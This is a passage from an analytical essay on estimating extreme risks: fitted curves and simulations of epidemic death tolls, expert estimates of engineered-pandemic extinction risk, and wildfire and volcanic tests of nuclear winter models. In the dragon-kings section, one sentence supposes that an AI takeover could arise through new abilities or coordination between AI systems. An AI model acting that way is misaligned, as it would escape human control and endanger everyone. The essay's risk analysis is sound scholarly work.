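The transformation solves the problem of the infinite average but adds no knowledge about very large epidemics. It changes even the Black Death's toll by less than 1%, from 137.5 to 138.7 million. There are no observations near the ceiling, where it changes tolls a great deal. Under the fitted curve, any epidemic that passes 200,000 deaths has about a 1 in 800 chance of killing 99% of humanity. That figure depends on the formula's use of a logarithm, and another function that rises to infinity at the same ceiling would have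 given a different one.

### Other curves through the same data

The fit is also uncertain within the range of the data. Cirillo and Taleb report a standard error of 0.52 on ξ, which puts the tail exponent roughly between 0.4 and 1.7. That interval includes all three rows of the table above. To test their result, they made 10,000 copies of the data with each toll changed by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed. The best-fitting exponent stayed below 1 in every copy.

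Corral's *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, fits them at least as well. A log-normal also has a heavy tail, but its average is finite and its effective exponent rises slowly as events get larger. Corral's log-normal fits all 72 tolls, while his power law fits only the 43 above 33,000, with an exponent of 0.34. That exponent rises as he raises the threshold, as it would with log-normal data. The log-normal stops offering a significant improvement over the power law only when the data are limited to the 21 largest epidemics. Corral also generated artificial log-normal data and applied the two tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for a power law. He could not distinguish the results from those for the real data.

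The choice between the curves matters most for epidemics larger than any on record, where there is no evidence to settle it. Given an epidemic that kills a million people, Corral's power law implies a 1-in-22 chance that it would kill eight billion, and his log-normal implies about 1 in 590. Neither figure is credible as an estimate of extinction risk. Even the log-normal gives a far higher probability than a power law with an exponent of 1.

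Corral also objects that the list is missing epidemics. It contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. Cirillo and Taleb removed recorded epidemics at random, which cannot correct for epidemics that nobody recorded. Corral therefore repeated the analysis on the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, where the record is more even, and got nearly the same exponent, 0.33. So the gaps seem to affect the shape of the curve less than the rate in step 3, where they made a fivefold difference.

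### Letting the rate change

A single rate for 2,400 years is hard to defend even with a perfect record. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) do not assume a constant rate in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls, and defined an epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7. They stopped at 1945 to exclude epidemics that vaccines or modern treatments had cut short.

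The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, but their intensities followed one generalized Pareto distribution across almost four orders of magnitude, with a tail exponent of 0.71. Marani and colleagues keep that distribution fixed and let the number of epidemics vary. If P is the chance that one epidemic stays below a given intensity, the chance that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is Pⁿ. They average Pⁿ over the actual yearly counts in a 20-year window and subtract that average from 1 to get the chance that a year in that window has an epidemic at least that intense.

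On their curve, about 1 epidemic in 280 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. Around 1918, new epidemics were frequent enough that such an event had a return period of 181 years. Between 2000 and 2019, a new epidemic began only about every three years, and the return period rose to 877 years, with a 95% range of 730 to 1,081. A conventional model with a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods. For an event as intense as COVID-19, the return period today is 129 years. These figures reflect a 2023 correction that more than doubled the return periods Marani and colleagues first published, which were 400 years for a 1918-scale event and 59 for one like COVID-19.

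Some studies find that deforestation and other environmental changes are making new diseases emerge more often. If the rate tripled, a 1918-scale event would have a return period of 292 years. But Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* that better detection could explain much of the recorded rise in outbreaks since 1960, since genetic tests and faster communications spread over the same decades. A model that estimates a changing rate from recorded outbreaks will overstate the increase in disease if detection improved over the period.

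Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to a disease that would kill everyone within a year, an intensity of 1,000, gives a yearly probability of about 1 in 35,000. If the risk had always been that high, humans would have had about a 1-in-300 chance of lasting 200,000 years. Human survival is therefore evidence against the extrapolation, though it is stronger evidence against the 1-in-12,000 figure from Duke-NUS.

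Such figures can change by orders of magnitude with the choice of threshold. The blog post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits power laws to the same team's data, recast as the share of the world population that died in each year since 1500. As its author restricted the fit to worse and worse years, the yearly probability of extinction rose to 0.08%, fell to one in a million, rose to 0.001%, and fell to about 10⁻³⁴ when only the two worst years remained. The nine worst years all fall in the 16th century, mostly because European diseases were killing people in the Americas. The author had also multiplied that century's death tolls more than tenfold to allow for missing records, using guesses based on data on wars. One reader pointed out that no large population today is as isolated from the rest of the world's diseases as Native Americans were, so exposure has changed as well. The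 author agreed, and put the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic below 1 in 10 billion a year, which suggests little faith in the fitted numbers.

### Simulating epidemics

An alternative is to simulate the epidemics that might happen next year, much as insurers simulate hurricanes. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) does this for influenza, new coronaviruses, and viruses such as Ebola. Each simulated epidemic starts when a virus passes from an animal to a person. The model draws the virus's properties at random from ranges based on past data, then simulates its spread through a world with realistic travel, health systems and vaccination campaigns until transmission stops. Repeating this millions of times produced a catalogue of 100,000 versions of next year. The exceedance probability for a given size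 is the share of those years in which an event at least that large begins.

For respiratory diseases the catalogue gives these chances:

| Deaths worldwide | In any year | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

The average is 2.5 million deaths a year, of which influenza contributes 1.6 million and coronaviruses 0.9 million. Very few years would be close to the average. Half of the simulated events kill about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths.

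The choice of method can change the estimate considerably. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) fitted a curve to influenza pandemics since the 1700s and to modelled data for the severe ones, and estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year from influenza. The simulation's estimate is more than twice that. Large pandemics are also more frequent in the simulation than in Marani and colleagues' estimates. An event as severe as COVID-19 has a return period of 33 to 50 years in the simulation, compared with 129 years in theirs. If the 1918 influenza killed the same share of today's population as Marani and colleagues assume it did then, it would cause about 135 million deaths. The return period for a toll of that size is 200 to 333 years in the simulation, compared with their 877. The comparison is rough because one team counts total deaths and the other counts deaths per year.

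For the very largest events, the order reverses. In the catalogue, the 20-year event kills 5.6 million people and the 100-year event kills 68 million, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.6, close to the historical fits. But the 1,000-year event kills only 220 million, so the exponent between the 100-year and 1,000-year events is about 2. With Marani and colleagues' exponent of 0.71, the death toll would rise from 68 million to about 1.7 billion over the same interval. The simulation and the fitted curves have similar slopes over the range where history has many events, but they diverge beyond it.

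A fitted curve only extends the trend in the sizes of past epidemics, while a simulation models how an epidemic spreads. A simulated epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect or when governments respond, so the tail of the size distribution bends without a formula that imposes a ceiling. The model can also include factors missing from the historical record, such as air travel on today's scale or a vaccine not yet in wide use. Madhav and colleagues add that small samples from a heavy-tailed distribution usually make the tail look too light, because the rarest events have not happened yet. When they fitted curves to past outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses, the tail grew heavier as they added more recent outbreaks, although they think the outbreaks may also be getting worse.

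The simulation requires many more assumptions. Its confidence intervals cover only the randomness of drawing from the catalogue, not the possibility that the model is wrong. Some of the data and code is commercial, so outsiders cannot fully check the model. The team compared it with the 2009 influenza pandemic, but that pandemic was mild, so the comparison cannot show that the 0.6% chance of 100 million deaths is well calibrated. The catalogue also leaves out pathogens unknown to science, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so Madhav and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They acknowledge that a massive pandemic might provoke a far stronger response than any in the model, or cause societies to collapse, and that the simulation represents neither.

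### How much depends on 1918

Bell and colleagues object that a single event determines many estimates of average pandemic deaths. Their main example is Bernstein and colleagues (2022), who scaled deaths from outbreaks since 1918 to today's population and got an average of 3.3 million a year. The 1918 influenza raises that average almost tenfold. It struck before antibiotics, and researchers widely believe that most of its victims died of secondary bacterial infections, which doctors can now treat. Bell and colleagues therefore consider it a poor basis for predicting future deaths.

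The first half of the objection is strong against averages but much weaker against fitted curves. A century-long average treats the 1918 influenza as a once-a-century event only because it happened once in the century studied. In a fitted curve, the other epidemics also help determine how rare it is, so analysts can keep 1918 in the data as long as they estimate its frequency instead of assuming it. Corral's shorter data set provides a test, since it leaves out the Black Death, the largest event of all, and the exponent barely changes. Using a model in which the rate of new epidemics can change, Marani and colleagues find that the conditions of 1918 no longer hold because new epidemics have become less frequent. Bell and colleagues cite the resulting return period of 877 years approvingly, and note that intervals that long would cut Bernstein and colleagues' average several-fold.

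Marani and colleagues let the number of epidemics change but not their severity, and they took the severities entirely from the years before 1945 to exclude the effect of modern medicine. Their 877 years is therefore the return period of an epidemic that would be as intense as 1918 if nobody could treat it. With antibiotics available, an epidemic that actually killed as many people should be rarer. COVID-19 poses the reverse problem because its death toll already reflects lockdowns and other controls. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. At eight times the intensity, COVID-19's return period is 523 years instead of 129.

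Models can also let severity change over time. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza deaths with capped power laws whose exponent changes over time, so that the risk of a bad year declines gradually after each pandemic. The simulation by Madhav and colleagues includes medical technology directly, so it is the best suited of these methods to address the objection. But it still relies on an assumption about how well treatment would work in a pandemic several times larger than any that modern hospitals have faced.

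### Dragon kings

All these fits assume that the largest events come from the same process as the rest. The physicist Didier Sornette proposed that some do not, and he named these exceptions *dragon kings* in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). They are produced by a mechanism that is absent, or not fully active, in smaller events. The "king" refers to countries where the wealth of ordinary people follows a power law and the royal family is far richer than that law would predict.

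The original evidence came from stock markets, where Sornette and a colleague measured falls in price from peak to trough. The most extreme falls were 10 to 100 times as frequent as the distribution of the others implied, according to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024). Someone who fitted the ordinary falls perfectly would still have underestimated the frequency of crashes by that factor.

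*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) illustrates the mechanism with a model in which blocks joined by springs stick and slip as they are dragged across a rough surface. With soft springs, the sizes of the slips follow a power law. With stiff springs, the blocks begin to move in step, and slips that involve the whole system occur much more often than the power law predicts. An experiment on epilepsy found a similar change. In nine rats given low doses of a convulsant drug, seizure energy followed a power law. In 19 rats given the highest tolerable dose, there was an additional group of very large seizures. In both cases, stronger connections between the parts created a kind of event that did not occur in the weakly connected system, so no analysis of that system's records would have revealed it.

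It is uncertain how common dragon kings are outside such models. Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of them in many systems but admit that data are scarce, and Sornette acknowledges in his original paper that there is no single method for identifying them. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review of the wider field, calls the evidence inconclusive in several cases. A few large events above a fitted line may be dragon kings or chance. A tail can also fall below the line, as the simulated one does, so the possibility of dragon kings does not justify raising every estimate.

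An extreme event may involve something that smaller events lack. In a natural pandemic, this could be social collapse, which Madhav and colleagues left out of their model and which would add deaths from hunger and untreated illness that moderate epidemics don't cause. Someone could also engineer a pathogen to combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. An AI takeover is a clearer example than either, because it would probably require abilities, or a degree of coordination between systems, that played no part in the AI accidents recorded so far.

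## From natural outbreaks to engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic would spread from person to person as natural ones do, but it would begin with a decision or a laboratory mistake, and somebody would have chosen at least some of the pathogen's properties. Analysts cannot learn from natural epidemics how often people will try to engineer such a pathogen or how well they will do it. They therefore combine data on natural epidemics with data on laboratory accidents, biological attacks or terrorism, or they ask experts.

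In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the chance of human extinction from biological weapons and risky research in three ways. They present the results as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

### A survey, an accident rate and a power law

The survey took place at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Spread evenly over 92 years, 2% is about 1 in 4,600 a year. In their discussion of costs, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 0.05% to 2% as the range for this model, although the lower figure is for natural disease. Researchers can ask about the target event directly in a survey, so they don't need to extrapolate. But the answers are useful only if the participants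 know something about the probability, and nobody had tested their forecast calibration or corrected for who chose to answer. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do.

The accident model starts with research on potential pandemic pathogens, which are agents that could spread uncontrollably and make people severely ill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States starts a global pandemic, a range they take from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They then make three adjustments.

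1. They double the figure, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.
2. They multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the United States. The yearly chance of a pandemic is now 0.016% to 0.8%.
3. They multiply by 1 in 10,000, their assumed chance that such a pandemic is existential. The result is between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year.

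The last step is by far the weakest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" but very conservative, and the final estimate is proportional to it. Gryphon modelled pandemics that kill 4 million to 80 million people, so its work doesn't show whether one could kill everyone. The curves that Corral fitted to natural epidemics don't help either. They give implausibly high chances of an epidemic killing everyone, which would raise the estimate by a factor of about 17 or 450.

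The power-law model extrapolates from the sizes of past attacks. Earlier research found a tail exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. If every attack kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that losing five billion people leads to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year. For war, they use an exponent of 0.41 and assume one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons are responsible for the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction, which gives 0.5 in a million a year.

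Extending the trend to five billion deaths is an obvious weakness, but the estimate also mishandles small attacks. The formula applies only to attacks that kill at least one person, while the rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. That rate comes from 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Using one deadly attack in 42 years instead lowers the terrorism estimate from 1.4 to about 0.03 in a million. The data also mix different mechanisms of harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is the work of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attacks injured thousands of people and killed 22 with nerve gas, which does not spread from one victim to the next.

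### Counting attacks and accidents

Biological attacks are rare. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, they make up 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events recorded between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02%. This is about 0.8 attacks a year, and other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use of biological weapons by states in the 85 years to 2000, a rate of about 20% a year. They halve this rate because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are infrequent. The worst case they cite is a Japanese attack on China that caused a regional outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths.

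Laboratory accidents are more common, but estimates of how common vary widely. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious agents, about 1.7 a year. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, or 14 a year. Canada has a national reporting system, and Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, report 71 confirmed incidents there in 2024, as many as Manheim and Lewis found in four decades. Some of the difference comes from Canada's broader definition, but under-reporting elsewhere must explain much of the rest.

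Some laboratory accidents are more likely than others to be missing from the record. Williams, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter in a 2025 World Bank volume, that an escape that infects nobody may go unnoticed, while people responsible for a large outbreak have strong reasons to hide it. The recorded accidents are therefore skewed towards those of middling severity in relatively open countries. The opportunities for accidents have also changed, since the world had only a few maximum-containment laboratories in the 1980s and about 69, including some under construction, by 2022.

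Counting one or two disputed pandemics as human-caused can double or triple the estimated base rate. The leading explanations for the 1977 influenza pandemic are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. Most experts think COVID-19 probably had a natural origin, but Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which about a fifth of respondents thought another origin more likely than not. If people caused neither pandemic, Laplace's rule applied to the 81 years since 1945 puts the chance of a human-caused pandemic next year at 1.2%. The estimate rises to 2.4% if people caused only the 1977 pandemic, and to 3.6% if they caused both.

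### How much the reference class matters

The table compares estimates of the yearly chance of extinction. The estimates use slightly different definitions, but they differ by far more than the definitions can explain.

| Reference class | Yearly chance of extinction | How the estimate gets from the data to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural epidemics, 1600–1945 | 1 in 35,000 | Extends the curve of Marani and colleagues |
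| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | Assumes 1 in 10,000 pandemics is existential |
| Chemical and biological terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | Extends a power law, then assumes 10% |
| The same, counting only deadly biological attacks | 1 in 30 million | Extends a power law, then assumes 10% |
| War | 1 in 2 million | Extends a power law, then assumes 10% twice |
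| Terrorism of all kinds | 1 in 17 billion | titotal's extension of the trend in deaths |
| None (2008 survey) | 1 in 4,600 | Opinion |

Excluding the survey, the highest estimate is nearly 500,000 times the lowest. The estimate for all terrorism should be at least as high as the one for chemical and biological attacks, because it includes biological terrorism. It is about 24,000 times lower, so at least one of the two extrapolations is badly wrong. A likely reason is that bombs and guns dominate the general terrorism record. They stop killing when the attack ends, so their death tolls are a poor guide to a weapon that spreads by infection.

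The highest of the data-based figures comes from natural epidemics, but 200,000 years of human survival gives some reason to doubt it. An estimate based on natural epidemics can therefore overstate the risk by extrapolating poorly, even though it leaves out deliberate design, the main reason to worry about engineered pathogens.

### What intent and design change

Natural selection does not favor pathogens for killing people. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread, so selection can work against one that is both extremely deadly and extremely contagious. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated and others eventually infect more than 95% of a population, but no known disease combines the worst of every property. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that biotechnology might make such combinations possible. In another paper, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Future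 of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, they attribute "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency.

An attacker can also plan around defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but existential risk by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen that posed such a risk would probably intend it to defeat medical countermeasures. Although both numbers are assumptions, they illustrate why the mechanism condition and the defences condition tend to fail together when somebody is trying to cause harm.

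The sizes of past attacks reflect what the attackers wanted as well as what they could do. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and that al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have little reason to carry out a small attack, so they might not appear in the record until the means existed.

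Comparing people's estimates for natural and engineered pandemics shows how much they adjust for intent and design. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by specialists in biological risk and by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions.

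| Estimate | Natural | Engineered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| Biorisk experts, extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 2008 survey, extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | 40 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Biorisk experts, a tenth of humanity dead | 0.85% | 3% | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dead | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 |

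Both groups estimate that engineered and natural pathogens are similarly likely to cause a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. They disagree mostly about extinction, for which there are no data.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They expected more biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did (3.4 compared with 2). But their median forecast for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2. Yet the experts put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen 100 times as high as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their forecasts for particular routes, or may have had in mind a route the questions left out. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the 1% estimate is weak evidence.

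### Ord and Thorstad on 1 in 30

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) searches the relevant chapter of *The Precipice* for an argument that leads to Ord's figure of 1 in 30, and objects that the figure has almost no support. Ord points out that dangerous pathogens have escaped even from secure laboratories, and that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists. He adds that deterrence might tempt states to build a pathogen that threatens everyone. His most important argument is that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, so more people will be able to start a pandemic, until eventually one of them wants to. Aum Shinrikyo is his main example of a group with that motive.

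Thorstad accepts many of these facts but denies that they support an estimate anywhere near 1 in 30. Gryphon's long report for the US government modelled no death toll above 80 million. Thorstad quotes an expert on the Soviet programme who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts with biological agents failed, and Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree with Ord that it did. Because so few groups have ever sought human extinction, including or excluding one makes a real difference to any base rate.

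He thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is unsupported too, and doubts that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce a single existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the repeats should be of natural pandemics in general, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. This objection seems right. Ord thinks most of the natural risk comes from a collapse with no recovery, and the fossil record doesn't put an upper limit on that risk.

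Thorstad is persuasive on the central point. Ord does not derive 1 in 30 from data or a model, and his estimate is more than 200 times the highest result from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's accident and power-law models. But that gap does not show that 1 in 30 is too high. Both models are based on past conditions, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that this leaves out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. Thorstad also starts from the view that extinction through terrorism is astronomically unlikely before one looks at specific arguments. That view needs a reference class too, and the obvious one is attacks by people with older tools.

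How well past attacks predict future ones depends on why the attackers failed. If they lacked the skill, better technology could remove that obstacle, and their record is a poor guide to 2085. If hardly anyone wanted to start an epidemic, perhaps because nobody can control whom it infects, technology would change less. There is historical evidence for both explanations. The history is a good reason to expect the next biological attack to kill few people or none, but it is far too limited to support an estimate of either 1 in 30 or close to zero for the rest of the century.

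### Estimates for smaller epidemics

Two studies from 2025 estimated the risk of events closer to the available data. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, that an individual or a group of up to five would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Both figures are baselines, before the studies add the effect of new AI capabilities.

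No biological weapon is known or suspected to have killed 100,000 people. If the yearly risk of an attack that deadly had been 0.3% since 1945, the chance of 81 years without one would be 78%, so the record fits the experts' figure. The record fits a yearly risk of 0.03% even better, and it would not be very surprising if the risk were 1%.

Righetti's method shows where the uncertainty comes from. He estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus and escape detection, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often a release would grow into an epidemic, which he puts at 20%. For the rate of attempts he compares several reference classes:

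- Known cases of people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year for every million people with a science degree.
- Plots to assassinate US presidents, which he uses as a stand-in for a rare and extreme crime, suggest about 0.1 per million.
- Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share who act on such beliefs gives at least 0.00002 to 0.01 per million.
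- Experts and forecasters in his survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates.

The highest of these estimates is five million times the lowest. Righetti treats the survey as an upper limit and the calculation from beliefs as a lower one, and settles on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience. These figures are reasonable, but they rest on his judgment, and the final risk is proportional to them. Foiled and abandoned plots may never become public. For ricin, a poison that has attracted many amateurs, he finds about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow this uncertainty, but nobody can do so by studying natural outbreaks.

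### What natural outbreaks can still supply

The record of natural outbreaks is useful for modelling what happens after an engineered epidemic has begun. For example, an analyst adapting the simulation by Madhav and colleagues to engineered pandemics would have to replace the animal origin of each epidemic and the range of properties the virus can have. The rest of the model describes people and institutions, which would be much the same whatever the disease's origin.

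Past outbreaks can therefore show how fast infections move between cities, how long health authorities take to notice them, how soon a vaccine arrives, and how well basic measures work. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province had cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Evidence about the burden on hospitals also applies to engineered pandemics, because that burden depends on how many people fall severely ill at once and how many beds and staff there are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that treating symptoms can greatly reduce the share of patients who die even when no drug or vaccine exists.

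Data from natural outbreaks are most reliable for an engineered pathogen that behaves like a natural one. They are less reliable if its designer has made it harder to detect or treat, or if an attacker releases it in several places at once, since natural outbreaks usually give health authorities a single starting point to trace. A planner can still use the data to estimate how many intensive care beds a city would need if somebody released a virus as severe as the 1918 influenza. To decide how much to spend on those beds, the planner also needs the probability of a release, which can be estimated only from opinion and short lists of past attacks and accidents.

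## Volcanoes and wildfires as tests of nuclear winter models

Past epidemics give analysts a starting rate and range of death tolls, but they have neither for nuclear winter, because no war has put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Eruptions and wildfires can only help analysts study the mechanism and severity. The theory of nuclear winter describes a sequence of physical steps, and some natural events involve one step without the others. If a model reproduces that step, there is more reason to trust that part of the model.

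### The chain from detonation to crop loss

Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would produce soot, fine particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight. Hot air would carry some of the soot upwards. Most of it might stay in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain removes particles within about a week. Soot that reached the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain, could remain for years. Sunlight would heat this soot, which would warm the air around it and make the smoke rise further, a process called self-lofting. Winds would then spread the smoke around the world. With less sunlight reaching the ground, temperatures and rainfall would drop and harvests would shrink.

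The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, covers this whole chain and warns that each step adds uncertainty. The table shows which events provide evidence about each link.

| Link | Events that test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detonations | None | How many weapons, and on what targets |
| Fires | Hamburg 1943, Hiroshima and Nagasaki 1945 | Whether modern cities would burn in the same way |
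| Soot produced | Wildfires, in part | How much soot a burning city makes |
| Height reached | Kuwait 1991, British Columbia 2017, Australia 2019–20 | Whether city smoke would rise as wildfire smoke does |
| Time aloft | The same wildfires, volcanic eruptions | How long smoke rich in soot would last |
| Cooling | Tambora 1815, Pinatubo 1991 | The effect of soot, in far larger amounts |
| Crop loss | Tambora, though historians' accounts are disputed | How farmers and governments would respond |

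To test one link, a modeller gives the model the conditions observed at the start of that link, such as the mass and initial height of the smoke, and compares the output with what instruments recorded at the end. The comparison is most informative when it includes observations that the modeller did not use to tune the model. The transfer conditions apply to each link separately, so an event can meet them for one link but not for another.

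The wartime fires show how much the early links depend on local circumstances. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inwards. The fire at Nagasaki burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because there was less to burn, firebreaks stopped it, or hills blocked the heat of the explosion. The smoke over Hamburg rose to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the bottom of the stratosphere at that latitude. Nobody measured how much soot any of these fires sent that high.

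### Kuwait, where the smoke stayed low

Early in 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, had warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and estimated that the wells were producing about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The smoke absorbed at least three quarters of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, but it stayed too low in the atmosphere to do the damage Sagan had warned of, and it soon disappeared. There was also less smoke than forecasters had expected, and it was less black.

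Sagan was wrong mainly about how high the smoke would rise. The wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, each with its own plume, whereas a firestorm heats a wide area at once. The National Academies committee cites simulations in which a compact burning area sends smoke higher than a line of fire of the same size, because less surrounding air mixes into the rising column. It also cites a 2020 simulation of nuclear war in which smoke that rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate. The Kuwait fires are therefore compatible with nuclear winter after a war that causes firestorms. But they show that a large amount of soot isn't enough, and that a leading expert could misjudge the height badly. After 1991, supporters of the theory needed a case in which smoke did rise by self-lofting.

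### British Columbia, where it rose

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia created a pyrocumulonimbus, a thunderstorm driven by a fire's heat, which carried smoke to an altitude of about 12 kilometres. Within two months the smoke had risen to 23 kilometres, well into the stratosphere, and satellites tracked it for more than eight months.

Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, simulated the plume in a climate model and varied the share of soot in the smoke. With 1% soot, the smoke rose to only 18 kilometres in two months, and with 5% it reached 25. A mix of 2% soot and 98% organic matter matched the observations best. When the team switched off the heating by soot, too little of the simulated smoke moved towards the tropics. Theorists had predicted self-lofting in the 1980s, and several instruments recorded it in this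 plume.

The model agrees with the data partly because Yu and colleagues chose the mass of smoke, the share of soot and the speed at which ozone destroys organic particles to fit the observations. This makes the agreement weaker evidence for the model. The result does have some independent support. Measurements of smoke from a 2013 wildfire had found a similar share of soot, and the model also reproduced unusual levels of ozone and water vapour that satellites detected near the plume. However, *Pyrocumulonimbus Events over British Columbia in 2017* notes that the conclusions of several earlier modelling studies of the fires depended strongly on the model. The satellite data leave little doubt that the smoke rose, but the estimate of 2% soot is less certain, as is any prediction for smoke with a different composition.

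The fire's smoke also disappeared faster than expected. Its lifetime, the time it took to fall to about 37% of its original amount, was around 150 days, compared with 250 days in a standard model that included only winds and mixing. The difference is probably because chemical reactions in the stratosphere, mainly with ozone, destroy organic particles. In *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a university press release, Toon said that a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

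Cutting the predicted length of a nuclear winter by 40% on this basis would be a mistake, because the reactions do not directly destroy soot, which might make up a much larger share of the smoke from a city. Most nuclear winter studies may also have underestimated the loss of sunlight. They left out organic particles on the assumption that these would vanish quickly, but in 2017 they lasted for months. In two sets of simulations that the National Academies committee reviewed, adding 15 million tonnes of organic matter to 5 million tonnes of soot increased the first-year loss of sunlight by about 20% in one and 75% in the other.

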